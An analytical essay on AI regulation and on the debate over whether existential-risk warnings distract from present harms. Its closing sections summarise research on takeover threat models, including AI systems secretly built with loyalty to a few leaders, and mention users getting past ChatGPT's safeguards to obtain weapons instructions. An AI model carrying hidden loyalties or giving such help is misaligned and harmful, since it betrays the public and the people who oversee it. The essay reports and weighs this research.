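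The model for approval before release was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) drew on a workshop of doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and former officials. Congress first required drug makers to prove safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, and added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. A company cannot market a drug until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong reason to do the research. The company and FDA staff agree beforehand on "end points", the measured results that will count as success. AI companies usually choose their own tests, and a rich one can budget for any fine. The institute also argued that regulators had paid too little attention to whether AI products work, even though nobody can weigh a product's risks against benefits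 that its maker has not demonstrated.

AI Now found that approval before release suits particular applications much better than the general models they are built on. A regulator can test software that screens job applicants, but cannot list in advance everything people might do with a chatbot. For general models, AI Now suggested looking to financial regulation instead. The difficulty with general models is a serious limitation, and it comes from the same problem AI Now had found in audits, which is that someone has to decide what counts as harm and what counts as passing. Requiring approval does change who bears the uncertainty, because the product stays off the market while experts argue, instead of remaining available as it does during a dispute over an audit.

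The AI Now Institute took no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It noted that fees from drug companies pay for the FDA's reviews, that staff move between the agency and the industry, and that heavy requirements can reduce competition. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson opposed the FDA model, calling approval for algorithms a recipe for technological stagnation. But Connor Dunlop and Merlin Stein, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), thought that FDA-style oversight could apply to general models too, from design to monitoring after release.

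### General-purpose AI in Europe

When "Confronting Tech Power" came out, EU legislators were still arguing about whether the AI Act should cover the developers of general-purpose AI. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated systems mainly by their intended use, so it largely left out models with no particular use. Ten industry associations opposed making developers liable and warned that doing so would hurt open-source software.

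Kak and Myers West gave two reasons for regulating a model's developers. Decisions about training data and design determine many of the model's later harms, and the businesses that license it cannot easily undo those decisions. The developers also profit from the licences. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected that good design cannot guarantee that a model's many uses will be safe. That is true, but it is a reason to regulate the users too, as Kak and Myers West wanted.

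The final Act, adopted in 2024, covers the developers. They must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

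Developers answer to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Their duties began in August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code that sets out how to comply, but Meta refused to sign it.

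AI Now got the coverage it asked for, but not a requirement for approval before release. Developers do much of the testing themselves, so the system resembles first-party auditing with an unusually large penalty.

### State laws and federal control in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

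New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports the same revenue threshold, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The legislature first passed a bill that would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and cut the fines. Because the legislature had already passed the ban, its removal is better evidence than the Washington law that disclosure can displace a ban.

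Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds audits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. If developers choose and pay their auditors, these will be second-party audits in AI Now's terms, even if the law calls them independent.

All three laws let the company write the safety framework, so a state can punish a developer for breaking its promises but not for promising too little. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its safety policy, which Myers West of the AI Now Institute had understood as a pledge to stop building models the company could not control. California's law requires a company to publish and justify such a change but does not prevent it. The fines are also small, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which the main duties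 begin. California does define catastrophic risk, roughly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from one incident. This definition partly answers the objection that auditors have no standard of harm, but it does not cover biased hiring software.

The AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warned that a federal law requiring basic disclosures and stopping states from going further could be as harmful as no regulation. The federal government did something quite different in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release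 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

The government thus gained something like the FDA's control over entry to the market, and losing the right to sell a model is a much heavier penalty than a $1 million fine. But under the FDA, a drug company knows what its trials must show. The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework in early November. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell what a developer has to prove, or whether officials are acting for safety or for political reasons. This matters more because the government was also in court with Anthropic over military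 use of the company's models.

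## The argument that talk of existential risk helps the industry

Many AI ethics researchers think warnings about human extinction help AI companies by drawing attention and regulation away from the harms AI already does. AI Now has become one of the best-known proponents of this argument, though its 2023 report made it only in passing.

### From a passing complaint to an accusation

In their executive summary, Kak and Myers West complained that the hype of early 2023 was drawing energy "toward far-off hypotheticals and away from the task at hand". They did not say which hypotheticals. In the chapter on large models, they argued that both excitement and anxiety made the models seem like a scientific turning point. They thought this distracted from well-documented problems such as discrimination, weak security and environmental damage, and from Big Tech's control of the models.

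One of their examples of anxiety was a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). Kak and Myers West did use the word "existential" in this discussion, but for the harms of language models described in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They did not accuse companies of spreading fear on purpose in either passage.

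Kak came closer to that accusation in an interview that The Atlantic published eight days before the report. The AI Now Institute put one passage from the interview on its website. Kak said that talk of futuristic and existential risks was distracting people from the fact that "the thing that really scares these companies is regulation".

The argument became sharper after 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Whittaker, by then president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Wong (2023), in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, that people were using "a fantastical,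 adrenalizing ghost story" to hijack attention. She called the doomsday predictions, together with companies' calls for a new AI agency, "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", because the companies would shape the agency and hollow it out. Myers West later said much the same to the journalist Garrison Lovely, who quotes her in Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* as calling existential-risk narratives a play "to take all the air out of the room".

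The AI Now Institute makes this argument most bluntly in *Artificial Power*, in the chapter on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at nearly any intellectual task. The chapter says that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. It argues that their warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful, which attracts users and investors. It adds that the warnings encourage the idea of an arms race with China and reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. Sincere warnings could have the same effects, so the argument doesn't depend on bad faith.

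This version of the argument depends on AI systems being much weaker than the warnings imply. The institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Whittaker had told Wong in 2023 that there were no fundamental step changes in how AI systems worked. AI has since improved too much for the argument to rely on its weakness. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in August 2025, Wong (2025) found the warnings more panicked but also "harder to dismiss".

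The distraction argument combines three claims, about attention, companies' motives and the effect on policy. Any of them could be true without the others.

### Do the warnings reduce concern about present harms?

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated possible effects of AI, including how likely each was and how much it would matter.

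The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

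Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence against the simple version of the claim, that a frightening headline makes people forget about biased software. But it measured reactions to a few headlines, and months of coverage might have a different effect. It also studied members of the public, while AI Now worries mainly about legislators, regulators and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, and notes that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues think influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

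The evidence from 2023 is mixed, but most of it counts against the distraction argument. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks, and Joy Buolamwini praised its breadth. Funding for AI ethics also continued. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants to ethics organisations that year, and in November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Google searches for AI Now, Whittaker and "algorithmic bias" held steady or rose after the spring's warnings, and Whittaker and Bender gained Twitter followers faster than before.

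The AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the best example in support of the argument. Three of its four round tables on risk concerned extreme dangers, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers replied that countries could handle present harms through their own laws and existing international talks, but catastrophic risks needed a global meeting.

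None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything to do with AI, so present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. The same difficulty arises in environmental politics. Exposure to outdoor air pollution fell in richer countries while climate change was coming to dominate the debate, but it might have fallen faster otherwise.

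### Do companies promote the fear for gain?

Bender told Wong that extinction talk makes the product seem "so powerful it might eliminate humanity", which is a kind of advertisement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave critics further grounds for suspicion. Two weeks before signing the extinction statement, he told a Senate panel that government intervention would be critical. Days after the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if the AI Act was too strict, and then withdrew the threat. Tech Policy Press's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* suggested that the timing of his signature was perhaps no coincidence, since speculative dangers were easier for AI's proponents to face than rules on copyright, privacy and policing.

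But many signatories had no AI product to advertise. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and one of the most cited researchers in the field, told Wong that AI might cause a world-ending catastrophe, either by itself or through people's use of it. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google that month so he could speak freely about the danger. The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, but two days later he concluded in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he should learn not to join group statements.

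The heads of the Big Tech companies, AI Now's main target, mostly played the danger down. Lovely (2024) collected their public remarks in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of general intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos thought it overhyped. Among the leaders of the largest technology companies, Lovely found only Musk saying explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, did sign the extinction statement, but most of the chief executives did not act as if Big Tech had a plan to promote fear of extinction.

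The charge is more plausible against OpenAI. Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded the company, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In September 2024, when OpenAI was much richer, he wrote an essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" that didn't mention extinction. Lovely thinks Altman's early fear was genuine and that investors and the prospect of regulation later made him quieter about it. One of Lovely's readers objected that the same history is consistent with Altman using fear to raise money and dropping it when it became inconvenient. The public record isn't enough to tell which account is right.

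As marketing, the warnings have had a downside. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who appear baffled that the public believed them. A self-interested person can also give an accurate warning, so the founders' motives don't affect whether the danger is real.

### California's SB 1047

The clearest test of the claim about policy came in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risk. It applied to companies that spent at least $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying one. CalMatters (2024) reported that these companies would have had to test whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure or develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer could have been liable if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill passed the Senate by 32 votes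 to 1 and the Assembly by 48 to 15.

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill. If fear of catastrophe mainly helped the industry, its largest companies should have welcomed the bill, or at least tolerated it. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google told lawmakers the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Microsoft told KQED that it had no position but would prefer a federal law. Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic said it was good on balance after getting most of the amendments it had asked for.

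The rest of the support came from safety advocates and some of the industry's usual critics. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists three co-sponsors: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Labour organisations also backed the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that staff of leading AI companies say it is feasible for those companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms.

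Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, his objections included a lack of empirical analysis and strict standards for even basic functions. Accountable Tech, one of the groups that had written *Zero Trust AI Governance* with AI Now the year before, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" in its *Statement on Gov. Newsom's Veto of California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024). AI Now does not seem to have taken a public position on the bill. Anthony Aguirre, head of the organisation behind the pause letter, responded in language much like AI Now's. His *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024) condemned the companies' "furious lobbying" and called for legislation to hold Big Tech to its commitments.

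Defenders of the distraction argument can still say that companies like talk of catastrophe as long as it leads to no binding law. Whittaker had predicted that they would strip any new regulator of its power, and the amendments that Anthropic requested did weaken the bill. The final version dropped the proposed regulator and let the state seek penalties only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent. Companies' interests also depend on the form of regulation. Licensing, which Altman had favoured in 2023, might protect established companies from new competitors, but Lovely points out that no company wants more liability.

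SB 1047 does not seem to have crowded out other laws. In the week it passed, the legislature was also working to make large online platforms take down election deepfakes and was considering a bill against automated discrimination. Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, by his office's count.

Some opponents even used present harms as an argument against the bill. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked Newsom in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) to pursue alternatives that addressed "concrete AI risks". Mozilla was defending open-source software and is not a Big Tech company, but larger interests had also found the distraction argument useful. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could, dismissed existential-risk advocates as unscientific. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*,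 noted how far Andreessen agreed on this with critics of Big Tech such as Whittaker. Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, which opposed the bill, also accused others in the industry of promoting fear to capture regulators.

### The attempt to ban state AI laws

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. Supporters said that companies could not cope with a patchwork of state rules. Kak testified against the ban before a House committee and argued in the press that the patchwork was hardly daunting, because the most sweeping state laws mostly required companies to disclose their use of AI, and others targeted specific abuses such as political deepfakes and sexual images made without consent. According to the AI Now Institute, she also warned that it may be impossible to catch up with technology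 companies once their business models are entrenched.

Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed the Senate to pass the ban. Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, and other safety organisations opposed the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote against it in the New York Times. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Kak said afterwards that a much broader and more diverse coalition for regulating AI had formed in recent months.

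The two camps had reason to work together, since the ban would have blocked state laws on both discrimination and catastrophic risks. Safety advocates can't take much credit for the result, because they were only part of a coalition that included many state officials from both parties. But in this case, fear of extreme risks gave AI Now more allies against the industry. The victory was incomplete, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

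### Replies and a middle position

Safety researchers do not seem to have answered "Confronting Tech Power" directly. They have replied to the general argument, particularly as Whittaker and the journal Nature made it in June 2023. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Wong that the companies' signatures might reflect genuine concern. He also wanted to end what he called an arms race between corporations that put development ahead of safety, a complaint similar to AI Now's. Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode Justice, called the choice between short-term and long-term risks a false one and said that both camps were up against the same companies.

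*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial, addresses how to treat unlikely disasters. The worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Critics who call extinction speculative therefore also have to show that it is extremely unlikely, or that nothing useful can be done about it yet.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) tried to make the second kind of case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the extinction statement. They accepted that recent progress had perhaps made a disaster with a rogue AI more likely. But they thought that people using AI recklessly or maliciously could cause the same harms much sooner, and that the greatest danger from technology has usually come from its owners using it to gain wealth and power. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or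 their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should be shutting down their data centres, and that if they thought the danger was further off, more urgent harms should come first. They also argued that institutions that learned to control today's systems would be better prepared for later ones.

This position keeps the strongest part of the distraction argument without requiring a conspiracy. Its weakness is that the choice it offers the signatories omits the possibility that the danger is several years away and that preparing for it will take just as long. People who believe this will not consider work on extreme risks a distraction, though those who find extinction fanciful will resent any time spent on it. Much of the quarrel over attention is therefore a disagreement about how large the risk is, which surveys of newspaper readers cannot resolve.

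### Concentrated power as a shared concern

Some safety research has since moved towards AI Now's main subject. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken political and economic institutions until they can no longer withstand a shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes another slow route. Governments and companies listen to ordinary people partly because they need those people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplied most of these instead, that incentive would weaken, and people could lose their influence even if no machine rebelled.

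*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is closer still to AI Now's concerns. Anyone who seizes a country today needs the obedience of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could replace them, especially if a few leaders had sole access to the best systems or had secretly built loyalty to themselves into widely used ones. They recommend audits for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of powerful capabilities. AI Now would probably agree that a few executives should not have such power. But it objects to the power companies already have over workers, customers and governments, and it relies more on competition law and organising than on technical checks.

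AI Now has also moved somewhat towards safety research. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, has a background in nuclear safety and often comments on military AI. When NBC News reported in October 2025 that users could get round ChatGPT's safeguards to obtain weapons instructions, Myers West said this showed the need for robust testing before release. SB 1047 would have required testing for a very similar danger.

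The institute remains much more suspicious of safety-minded companies than many safety researchers are. After Anthropic loosened its safety pledge in February 2026, Khlaaf told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that the company had always fallen short in preventing human harm, despite its reputation. The institute also lists her comments from that April on Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had declined to release to the public. She objected that the company's account of the software vulnerabilities involved left out many details outsiders would need to check its claims. Safety researchers need those details just as much, since they cannot judge how dangerous a model is from its maker's description alone.
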